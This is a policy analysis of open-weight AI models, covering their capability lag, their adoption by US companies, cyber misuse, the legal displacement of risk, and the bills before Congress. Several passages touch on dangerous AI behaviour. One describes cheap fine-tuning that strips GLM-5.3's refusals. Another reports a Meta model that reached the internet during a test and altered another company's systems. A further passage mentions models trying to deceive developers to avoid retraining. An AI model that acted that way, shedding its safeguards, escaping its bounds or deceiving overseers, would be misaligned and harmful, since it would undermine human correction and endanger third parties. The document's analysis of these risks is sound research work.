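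Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind but still led the open models with a score of 337. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a figure from release day makes open models look closer than they usually are. Raschka's release-day figures also show no steady trend. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

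Other estimates of the lag are longer. Those collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The lag is longer still for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on their cyber index, performs as well as closed models did six or seven months earlier.

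Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In attacks on simulated company networks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. One of those networks takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

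*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model | 93 days |
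| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

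The most informative result is that open models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and the makers of open models may do this more. Open models may also be worse at unfamiliar questions, or the private benchmarks may cover skills where they are weak. In each case, the lag measured on well-known tests is probably shorter than the true lag.

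Estimates of how far a single model lags can depend a lot on the choice of test. SemiAnalysis scored DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, almost level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* places the same model level only with Claude 3 Opus, which puts it nearly ten months behind.

A general index is also a poor measure of any particular danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open models overall, but Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training data. For safety, the hacking figures matter more than Raschka's figure of 93 days. No equally good public series exists for biological weapons.

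All of these estimates measure the lead from the date a closed model becomes available or its developer announces it. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have had equally good private models for some time before then, so the real lead may be longer than the table shows.

Mozilla's data hint that the gap could close. The length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's general estimate of the gap grew slightly over the past year, and catching up with a leader by learning from its outputs is easier than overtaking it.

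### Who already uses them

The best recent evidence on American companies' adoption of Chinese models comes from an investigation by the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), whose Republican chairmen want companies to stop depending on those models. The committees' report, published on 20 November, covers Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after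 an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays the report's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. The figure covers only open models, so it doesn't show how much use has moved away from closed ones. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Airbnb's two models do about 120 million jobs a year, but Airbnb needed to download each base model only once, while a programmer's automated test might download the same file every night without ever running the model.

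Revenue is also a poor guide to how widely a developer's models are used. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so their use of Chinese models doesn't appear in any developer's sales.

A third measure is the number of derivatives, or modified versions of existing models. Researchers at Stanford reported that 63% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. Many derivatives are experiments that nobody uses, but a derivative can also be a commercial product, such as Composer 2.

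Chinese open models had a large American user base by the time the EU could fine anyone under its AI rules. The companies in the House report are well-known businesses, not fringe operators hiding from regulators. They use the models for customer support and programming, where whether a model will help with weapons or hacking hardly matters.

### What attackers use

Misuse is harder to count than downloads. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, in which attackers used programs that direct an AI model through a whole break-in. The agency attributed the rise to the wide availability of these programs, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

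The resellers sell access to closed models without the developer's permission, so the NCSC's finding concerns both open and closed models. Martin does not say what share of the attacks involved each. Stricter customer checks by OpenAI or Anthropic could prevent many of the attacks if most relied on resold access, but would do little if most relied on open models.

The evidence from individual cases is also mixed. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. But in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its closed model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. As with other incidents, the public record probably understates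 the role of open models.

Open models can develop working cyberattacks. Epoch AI had the open model GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

The safeguards that come with an open model are also cheap to remove. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites tests in which GLM-5.3 refused about 95% of dangerous requests at first, but only 3% to 6% after modification costing an estimated $4,400.

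It's less clear how much extra harm this has caused. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsidered his position on their risks after a wave of critical software flaws was disclosed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he describes those disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but he also thinks the strain on emergency security teams looks like the system working. Disclosing a flaw is different from exploiting it, and some of October's disclosures came from people trying to fix problems.

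### What the law adds to price and privacy

People had good reasons to choose open models before legal pressure was a factor. The House chairmen gave three in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026): the models are capable, cheap and easy to customise. AISI adds that the models offer privacy and that the developer can't change or withdraw them.

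The price differences can be very large. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at DeepSeek's own prices, about a 45th as much. The price gap is smaller near the frontier, where Mozilla found that an open model scored two index points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price.

Legal costs can explain only a small part of this. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books was $1.5 billion, which is 3% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. If such a company raised its prices to recover the whole sum within a year, a job that had cost $97 on its closed model would cost about $100. The same job would cost about $30 on the open model. The saving from switching would rise from about $67 to about $70, and hardly any customers who had turned down the first saving would switch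 for another $3.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the security expert Mark Montgomery, who expects companies to ignore safety "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Nothing in the accounts of the three companies suggests that they chose Chinese models to avoid a law. That choice would have given them little legal advantage, since frontier-AI statutes impose duties on developers, not their customers.

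Legal pressure could matter more when it makes a closed model less useful. For example, a programmer who gets too many refusals from Fable 5's new classifier can try an open model the same day. Businesses abroad that lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days also now have a reason to consider a model that nobody can switch off.

Companies can often switch models easily. DoorDash told the committees that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could replace most of the others almost immediately. Customers who leave a closed model because of a temporary legal problem could therefore return as quickly.

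The 19 days without Fable 5 would be a good natural experiment. Researchers could check whether use of open models jumped above its existing trend on 12 June and fell again after 1 July. They would also need to check use of rival closed models, since a user who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google is still using a regulated developer's model. Nobody is known to have published such a study.

Some users could not move to a less exposed developer even if moving were free. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes a market in which people keep paying for the most intelligent model, while open models take over each task once they are good enough at it. Legal pressure should therefore mostly move users whose work an open model can already do, including customer support, routine coding and any attack that a six-month-old model can carry out.

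Legal pressure on the leading developers can also slow the spread of capability. The House chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy some of their abilities. If legal pressure makes closed developers check their customers more carefully, this copying gets harder. And if the pressure delays a closed model by a month, anyone learning from that model's outputs also starts a month later.

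### Napster and its successors

The music industry's campaign against file-sharing is a well-known case of enforcement that began with the market leader. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs never passed through Napster's servers, but those servers held the index of who had which songs, so a court could stop the service by ruling against one company. Record companies sued in December 1999. An appeals court largely sided with them in February 2001, and Napster shut down its network that July.

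The research firm Webnoize estimated that people downloaded 2.79 billion files through Napster in February 2001, its peak. In August, about a month after Napster closed, they downloaded 3.05 billion through the four leading alternatives.

Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since more homes were getting fast connections, and the alternatives already had users in February. Still, it's hard to believe that so much traffic appeared so soon without many former Napster users. Several of the new services also had no central index, which made them harder to shut down.

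From September 2003 the record industry also sued individuals, starting with 261 people and reaching about 35,000 by the end of 2008. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% late that year, though people who had just heard about the lawsuits may not have told pollsters the truth. The share rose to 18% by early 2004, partly because of new paid services. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006) avoided the problem of false answers by tracking what more than 2,000 users of file-sharing networks shared. The heaviest sharers cut back sharply after the legal threats, but the songs remained easy to find.

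In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, one of Napster's successors, because it had encouraged people to infringe copyright. Grokster closed that November. A court then shut down LimeWire, by far the most popular remaining program, in October 2010. Surveys by the NPD Group show what happened among Americans who used file-sharing for music:

| Program | Share of users before the shutdown | Share of users after |
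|---|---|---|
| LimeWire | 56% | 32% |
| FrostWire | 10% | 21% |
| uTorrent | 8% | 12% |

Programmers had built FrostWire from LimeWire's published source code, much as people build new models from published weights.

Yet file-sharing for music did decline, from 16% of American internet users in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010, by NPD's count. The surveys can't separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of cheap legal music, which had become much more convenient by then.

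Napster's history supports the worry about displacement, but Napster users gave up nothing by moving to a successor, because the copied songs were just as good. Someone who leaves the best closed model for an open one gets a model that is several months behind. For work that needs the newest abilities, including the most advanced attacks, that gap should keep more people from switching.

### Web vendors after the GDPR

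European privacy law had the opposite effect for a while. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and made websites answerable for what their technology suppliers, which provide services such as advertising and visitor statistics, did with visitors' data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect.

A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big suppliers, especially those that Google and Facebook owned. Market concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, rose by 17%. That sum is 1 when one company has the whole market and 0.1 when ten companies share it equally.

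The GDPR covered small suppliers as well as large ones, and much of the legal risk fell on their customers. Website owners who worried about a fine had reason to choose well-known suppliers with lawyers. The GDPR study suggests that customers can move towards the most regulated companies when they share the legal risk, but frontier-AI statutes give customers no such reason to do so.

By the end of 2018, though, the number of suppliers and the overall concentration had returned to about where they started, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The study measured market shares, not harm to privacy, so it doesn't show whether visitors were better off with fewer, bigger suppliers.

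### A break-even test

Enforcement against large developers can lower the risk from people who stay with them and raise the risk from people who leave. Whether total risk falls depends on three quantities:

- *r* is the share by which enforcement cuts the risk of each use at the covered developers.
- *d* is the share of their use that moves elsewhere because of it.
- *k* is how risky a displaced use becomes, relative to before.

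Set the original risk at 1. The use that stays contributes (1 − d) × (1 − r), and the use that moves contributes d × k. The sum is below 1 only if

**d < r ÷ (r + k − 1)**

Suppose enforcement cuts the risk per use at the largest developers by 30%, and use that moves to less exposed developers becomes twice as risky as it was before enforcement. Total risk then rises if more than about 23% of use moves (0.3 ÷ 1.3). If 10% moves, total risk falls to 0.83 times its original level, and if 40% moves, it rises to 1.22 times that level.

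| | Risk per use falls 10% | Falls 30% | Falls 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced use is 1.5 times as risky | 17% | 38% | 55% |
| 2 times | 9% | 23% | 38% |
| 5 times | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| 10 times | 1% | 3% | 6% |

These numbers are illustrative. Researchers have measured the capability lag, prices, downloads and how easy safeguards are to remove, but nobody has measured *r*, *d* or *k* for AI.

The figures for GLM-5.3 give some idea of how large *k* could be. Removing its safeguards raised the share of dangerous requests it answered from about 5% to at least 94%, about 19 times as many. If displaced use were 19 times as risky and enforcement cut risk by 30%, the break-even would be only 1.6%. But this compares one model with and without its safeguards, and answering a dangerous request does not by itself cause harm. Removing the safeguards would also hardly matter for uses such as Airbnb's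 customer support.

So *d* should measure how much of the risk moves, not how many customers do. Suppose 1% of a closed model's users account for all the danger, and half of them leave after a crackdown. The developer loses only 0.5% of its users, too few to notice in its sales, but 50% of the risky use has moved, which is more than twice the 23% break-even.

On the other hand, some attackers would have left anyway. A criminal who needs only what an open model can already do has little reason to use a closed one, whose developer keeps logs and can ban him. If he leaves for that reason, he doesn't belong in *d*, because enforcement didn't displace him. Enforcement can displace only people who would otherwise have stayed, such as an attacker who finds the closed model more capable and its safeguards easy enough to get around.

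When an attacker of that kind moves, *k* changes over time. If no open model can yet support the attack he has in mind, moving makes him harmless for now, and *k* is close to 0. Once an open model catches up, he can use it without being monitored, and *k* may be well above 1. If the lag is six months and *k* is 4 afterwards, *k* averages 2 over the first year and 3 over two years. With *r* at 0.3, the break-even falls from 23% to 13%, so a crackdown that looks like a success after one year could look like a failure after two.

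The formula leaves out growth. A court ended infringement on Napster's own network, so *r* was 1, and a song copied elsewhere was presumably about as harmful as before, so *k* was about 1. By the formula, total infringement could not have risen, but it did, because file-sharing was growing so fast. A study of AI misuse would also have to estimate how much misuse there would have been without enforcement.

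It also leaves out people who stop using AI for a task instead of moving to another developer, which lowers the risk. Nor does it account for the possibility that delaying closed models may slow the open models that copy them. And it adds risks together as if they were car accidents, which doesn't suit a harm that one competent attacker can cause.

### Time to prepare, or only a delay

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses and fix them before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. On this reading, concentrating the law on the leading developers makes sense even if the abilities spread later, because warnings appear first at those developers.

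How much the time is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months.

| Lag | Systems still vulnerable when open models catch up |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% |
| 7 months | 9% |
| 10 months | 3% |

The largest fall in the lag consistent with AISI's ranges is from 10 months to 4. With these made-up figures, that fall would leave eight times as many systems open to attack.

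The other reading is that controlling the leaders only delays harm. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. According to the House chairmen, an American developer reported five months later that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, could build complete attacks at a comparable level. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. That slightly overstates the case, since Lee and Barry found a lag of six to seven months for the same model in October, but a difference of a month or two doesn't change the argument. If a comparable model was available in less than half a year, rules that bind only the leaders can't keep a capability out of circulation for long.

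The NCSC found that attackers were getting in through weaknesses that organisations had known how to fix for years, which doesn't fit either reading neatly. Those organisations had enough time, so a longer lag would have helped them only if the warning that came with it had made them act. But for the newest flaws, even a few days can matter. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox worked after a fix was published but before it reached users, and Mozilla can shorten that interval.

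Preparation time helps much less against a weapon that can't be patched against, such as an engineered pathogen. Developing and distributing a vaccine would normally take longer than six months, and nobody could start before knowing which pathogen to expect. Governments can use a few months to tighten the screening of DNA orders or stock protective equipment, but they can't finish the defence before open models catch up. A delay still has some value, since it postpones any attack that depends on the capability.

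People who can't rent large servers, or don't want a cloud company to notice them, must wait longer for a model they can run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. On those figures, defenders have about four to seven months before an open model can hack as well as today's leading models, and perhaps another five to eight before one can do so on a home computer.

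## Proposals to change who is exposed

Most proposals to spread legal exposure more evenly would raise one factor of the expected sanction. Because the factors multiply, raising one achieves little while another stays close to zero.

Suppose a hypothetical foreign laboratory publishes its weights and causes $100 million of harm. There is a 50% chance that a law covers its conduct, if so a 40% chance that someone traces the harm to it, and then a 10% chance that a claimant or regulator wins a case. A court could seize $2 million of its assets. As in the earlier example, the chance of the harm is 20%, and the first $1 million of precautions halves it to 10%, so that spending saves the laboratory, on average, 10% of whatever sanction would follow the harm.

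| Change in the law | Expected sanction if the harm occurs | Saving from the first $1 million of precautions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Coverage is certain | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Detection is certain | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Successful pursuit is certain | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| The laboratory carries $100 million of insurance | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Successful pursuit is certain, and it carries the insurance | $20 million | $2 million |

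The precautions are worth buying only under the combination in the last row. Much of the debate in Washington is about coverage, the change that has the least effect on this laboratory.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

American law regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, partly because their products change too fast for a product-by-product approach. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating AI developers the same way. Its sample statute sets an illustrative threshold of $1 billion, covering anyone who spent more than that on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year or plans to spend that much in this one.

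They argue that training compute is becoming a worse measure of danger and harder to define. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding in 2024, though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Lawmakers who use compute must also decide whether to count a failed training run twice if the developer restarts it, and whether a model that keeps learning from its users is still in training. If a covered model invents a more efficient architecture, its developer could use that architecture to train an equally capable successor below the threshold.

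Some serious failures don't come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or miss a saboteur on its staff. Dozens of small models working together could also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the threshold.

A spending test would bring in a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold leaves out of the top tier. It would also bring in a big company whose models each stay below 10^26 FLOP. The definition would have to count affiliates, as California's does, or a company could avoid the test by splitting its spending between two subsidiaries.

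A $1 billion spending threshold would exempt developers that spend less. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes staff and earlier experiments, but the company could pay for nearly 180 such runs before reaching $1 billion. People who modify other developers' models spend far less.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold for entity-based regulation. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and they would rather have a government with little technical expertise concentrate on those than also try to regulate start-ups. Their approach would make the law fall even more heavily on the largest developers. That makes sense if the danger stays with the companies that spend the most, but it does nothing about a model that matches the frontier six months later on a fraction of the budget.

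### Letting test results decide

A law could instead base its duties on what a model can do. It could then cover GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, regardless of how much compute Z.ai used to train it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not testing for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a test would reveal a dangerous capability, and that the new duties triggered by the finding would cost $50 million. Running the test would then add an expected cost of $15 million to the price of the test itself. A developer that considers only money would skip the test, and the public would not learn whether the model has the dangerous capability.

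Developers have less incentive to avoid testing if someone else runs the tests, or if every developer above a low compute threshold has to run them. The threshold would then determine which developers' models are tested, and any further requirements would depend on the results, much as Heim and Koessler recommended. Government institutes in the United States and Britain already test open models after release.

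The results still depend on how hard the testers try. A model that looks harmless can become dangerous six months later because someone has built better tools around it, even though its weights haven't changed. Experts also disagree about what counts as a warning sign. In some experiments, models have tried to deceive their developers to avoid retraining, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that researchers dispute whether this predicts behaviour outside the laboratory.

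Timing is the bigger difficulty for an open-weight model. If a test finds a dangerous capability after the developer has published the weights, defenders learn what to expect, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### Review before publication

In the summer of 2026, a closed Meta model called Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. The contractor running the test had misconfigured it. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, almost four weeks after opening the model to customers. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, from testing just because Meta plans to publish its weights.

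He wants every capable model, open or closed, to go through a safety review before release. This would cover American publishers of open weights, such as Meta and the start-up Reflection AI, which the White House's current procedure leaves out. The review would also take place at the last point at which *P(reached)* is high, because the publisher still has the only copy.

The usual objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards, so the model that passes the review isn't the one that criminals will use. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked. He replies to the objection that closed models can also lose their safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but the developer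 of a closed model can still ban the customer who removed them.

A better response is for reviewers to test the model in the form that attackers will use. OpenAI did this before publishing its open models in August 2025, when it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking and then tested it. Reviewers who did the same would give no credit for refusals, which anyone can remove cheaply, and some credit for lasting precautions, such as Moonshot's removal of hacking material from its training data.

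Reviewers also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a gate can constrain developers only as far as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, allows. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, the government could run the tests itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. If five laboratories each release four models a year and a review takes one team six weeks, CAISI needs two or three teams. If the law covered 200 models a year, it would need 23. A review that covers open models therefore needs a filter to select which models to examine, and choosing one raises the same problems as compute and capability thresholds.

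### Should open release lower a developer's duties?

MacCarthy and Atkinson both say publication shouldn't exempt a developer from the duty to reduce risk. MacCarthy treats publication as a separate business decision that doesn't affect that duty. Atkinson would make an exception for non-commercial research.

Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association led a campaign on the other side. According to MacCarthy, they were responding to hints from officials that the government would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. The open letter that Nvidia organised in July 2026 argues that restrictions would harm competition, security research and American influence, while foreign copies would remain available. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, has made similar arguments.

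The two sides agree on more than the campaigners suggest. MacCarthy calls banning all open models a terrible idea. But he also says a review is ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail it, and the campaigners' arguments apply to those bans too.

The argument about competition is strongest for models that would probably pass a review. Airbnb's customer-support model does nothing that a reviewer is likely to object to, and a review would take some of its developer's time and money. Security researchers do benefit from inspecting a model's weights and running it on confidential systems. A developer can give vetted defenders private access to a dangerous model, but then the developer chooses who counts as a defender.

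As for American influence, the best American open model is already about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. U.S. restrictions that applied only to American publishers would widen that gap. A rule that also covered foreign models wouldn't put American publishers at a disadvantage at home, but it wouldn't help them in other countries.

The point about foreign copies is harder to answer, because publishing a model adds little risk if attackers can already download an equally dangerous one from abroad. Reviewers could therefore ask whether a new model is more dangerous than those already available for download. Moonshot used a similar standard when it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. The weakness of this test is that one careless publisher relaxes it for everyone else, because the next developer can cite that release to justify publishing an equally dangerous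 model.

Equal duties also wouldn't produce equal results. If the law required every developer to cut the chance of a serious attack to the same level, a closed developer could count its monitoring, its power to ban customers and its ability to switch the model off. The publisher of an open model could count none of these, so it would fail more often with an identical model. MacCarthy's critics may see that as, in effect, a ban on the most capable open models. The outcome is defensible on safety grounds because closed developers do have more control over their models, but equal treatment would probably leave open developers worse off than they are now.

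Most of the parties have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and it publishes its own models. Start-ups get open models free. Anthropic sells access to closed models and wants strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Those rules would also bind competitors that give their models away. Atkinson used to work for a publisher of open models, and his position goes against that company's interests.

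### Hosts, clouds and market access

MacCarthy proposes enforcing bans through hosting sites and cloud companies. This would shift the target from a developer that is poor, foreign or anonymous to a company with American offices and plenty of money.

How much such a duty achieves depends on what the host has to do. Removing a model on request takes little effort. A site can also automatically block exact copies by comparing fingerprints, short codes computed from each file. But changing even one weight out of a trillion gives the file a completely different fingerprint. To recognise modified versions, the site would have to compare the weights themselves or test each model, and Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. If the law made hosts liable for anything they missed, they would have good reason to turn away all small publishers, including harmless ones.

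MacCarthy would also require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to pass the safety review before entering the American market. A developer that refused would lose its American customers, so the penalty would equal what those customers are worth to it.

That could be a lot for a laboratory that sells subscriptions in the United States, or hopes to, but it's a weak threat against one that gives its models away. If a ban forced Airbnb and DoorDash to stop using Chinese models, the developers would lose no sales, because neither company has ever paid them. The ban would instead burden the American users, who have no control over how the developer tests its models.

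MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities would remain out of reach, so he proposes an agreement with China limited to narrow technical risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He points out that the two countries' police already cooperate against child abuse networks and scam centres. He also thinks the White House weakened its position before safety talks with China, which were due to begin in September 2026, because exempting open models had left it with less to offer. However, China might comply only where it shares the concern. Moonshot's cuts and China's draft export controls on malware tools suggest that hacking is one such area.

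### Insurance

Compulsory insurance addresses the last factor, the developer's ability to pay. Suppose a law required the small developer in the first worked example to carry $100 million of cover. If claimants were certain to sue it successfully, an insurer would expect to pay out $20 million if the developer took no precautions and $1.25 million if it spent $4 million on them. If the premium reflected those figures, the developer would spend the $4 million.

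If the chance of a successful claim is again 5%, the insurer expects to pay $1 million when the developer takes no precautions. The first $1 million spent on safety would cut the premium by only $500,000, so the developer buys the cover and still takes no precautions. Insurance solves the problem of developers being unable to pay damages, but it encourages precautions only if the other factors are already reasonably high.

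The premium also has to depend on what the developer does. If an insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it charges both the same, and a fully covered developer then has no financial reason to be careful. An insurer can ask to inspect a closed developer's logs and its procedures for cutting off customers. It can assess an open model's weights before release, but nobody can lower the risk afterwards.

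The American nuclear power industry pools accident losses too big for any one company to cover. Each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The leading AI developers could form a similar pool, and each would then have a reason to watch the others.

A university or volunteer group couldn't afford to join. Requiring $100 million in cover or assets from anyone who publishes a model would end most non-commercial releases, almost all of them harmless. The publisher of a free model earns no money from it to pay a premium, and most of the benefit goes to other people. If the publisher had to insure against all the harm, it would withhold some models that do more good than harm. The requirement makes more sense for models that a test has found dangerous. Hosting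 sites could then ask for proof of insurance before accepting those models, which would give even foreign developers a reason to buy it. This combination worked in the table.

### The bills in Congress

Federal drafts changed quickly in 2026, especially on whether to override state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) and overridden state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing because it would override state laws.

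Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Its duties varied with the developer's size, and it set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators considered a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, again in a package that would override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The duty of care would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

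Two days after the first reports of those talks, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The drafts that followed included much of this. By early December there were three serious bills, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act.

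Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published in October, is more favourable to developers in several respects. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
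| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders | A model needs approval before release | Only for an imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Some overridden |

All four proposals focus on the frontier. Representative Scott Franklin praised the July version of FRONTIER for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most advanced systems. The wording of the threshold will determine whether those companies include a leading publisher of open weights. A revenue threshold of $500 million, as in the June draft, would exclude a laboratory that earned less than that, even if it gave away a model as capable as the best closed ones.

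MONITOR's licence suits open weights best, because the government would decide before the weights are published. The licence would bind American publishers and anyone else who needed American approval. A Chinese laboratory that uploaded its weights to a Chinese site would not need that approval, so the licence would have to come with duties on hosts and cloud providers.

SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would cover the Hugging Face hack, so the victims wouldn't have to rely on a strained reading of a computer crime law. If someone tells an open model with its safeguards removed to attack a hospital, this liability wouldn't apply, because the model is doing what its user intends. The new liability would therefore fall mostly on developers of autonomous agents, many of whom are already among the most exposed.

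Open-weight agents can also cause harm by accident, and a court would then have to decide whether a modified model still counts as the original developer's. If it does, the developer could owe damages for changes it never saw. But the developer would rarely be liable if any small change ended its responsibility, since most serious users change something. A workable rule might make liability depend on whether the modification caused the harm, though the victim would need access to both versions to prove it.

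Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson said of the draft's contents, "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft puts the company's business interests ahead of safety, and that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than today.

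Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a test because it lost two models to a sudden government order in June. At least one outside expert found the evidence for that order unconvincing, so there is a real case for requiring officials to prove the danger before they act. But "imminent" is a poor standard for open weights. A catastrophe may look remote before publication because nobody has misused the model yet, and by the time it looks imminent, thousands of people may have the weights.

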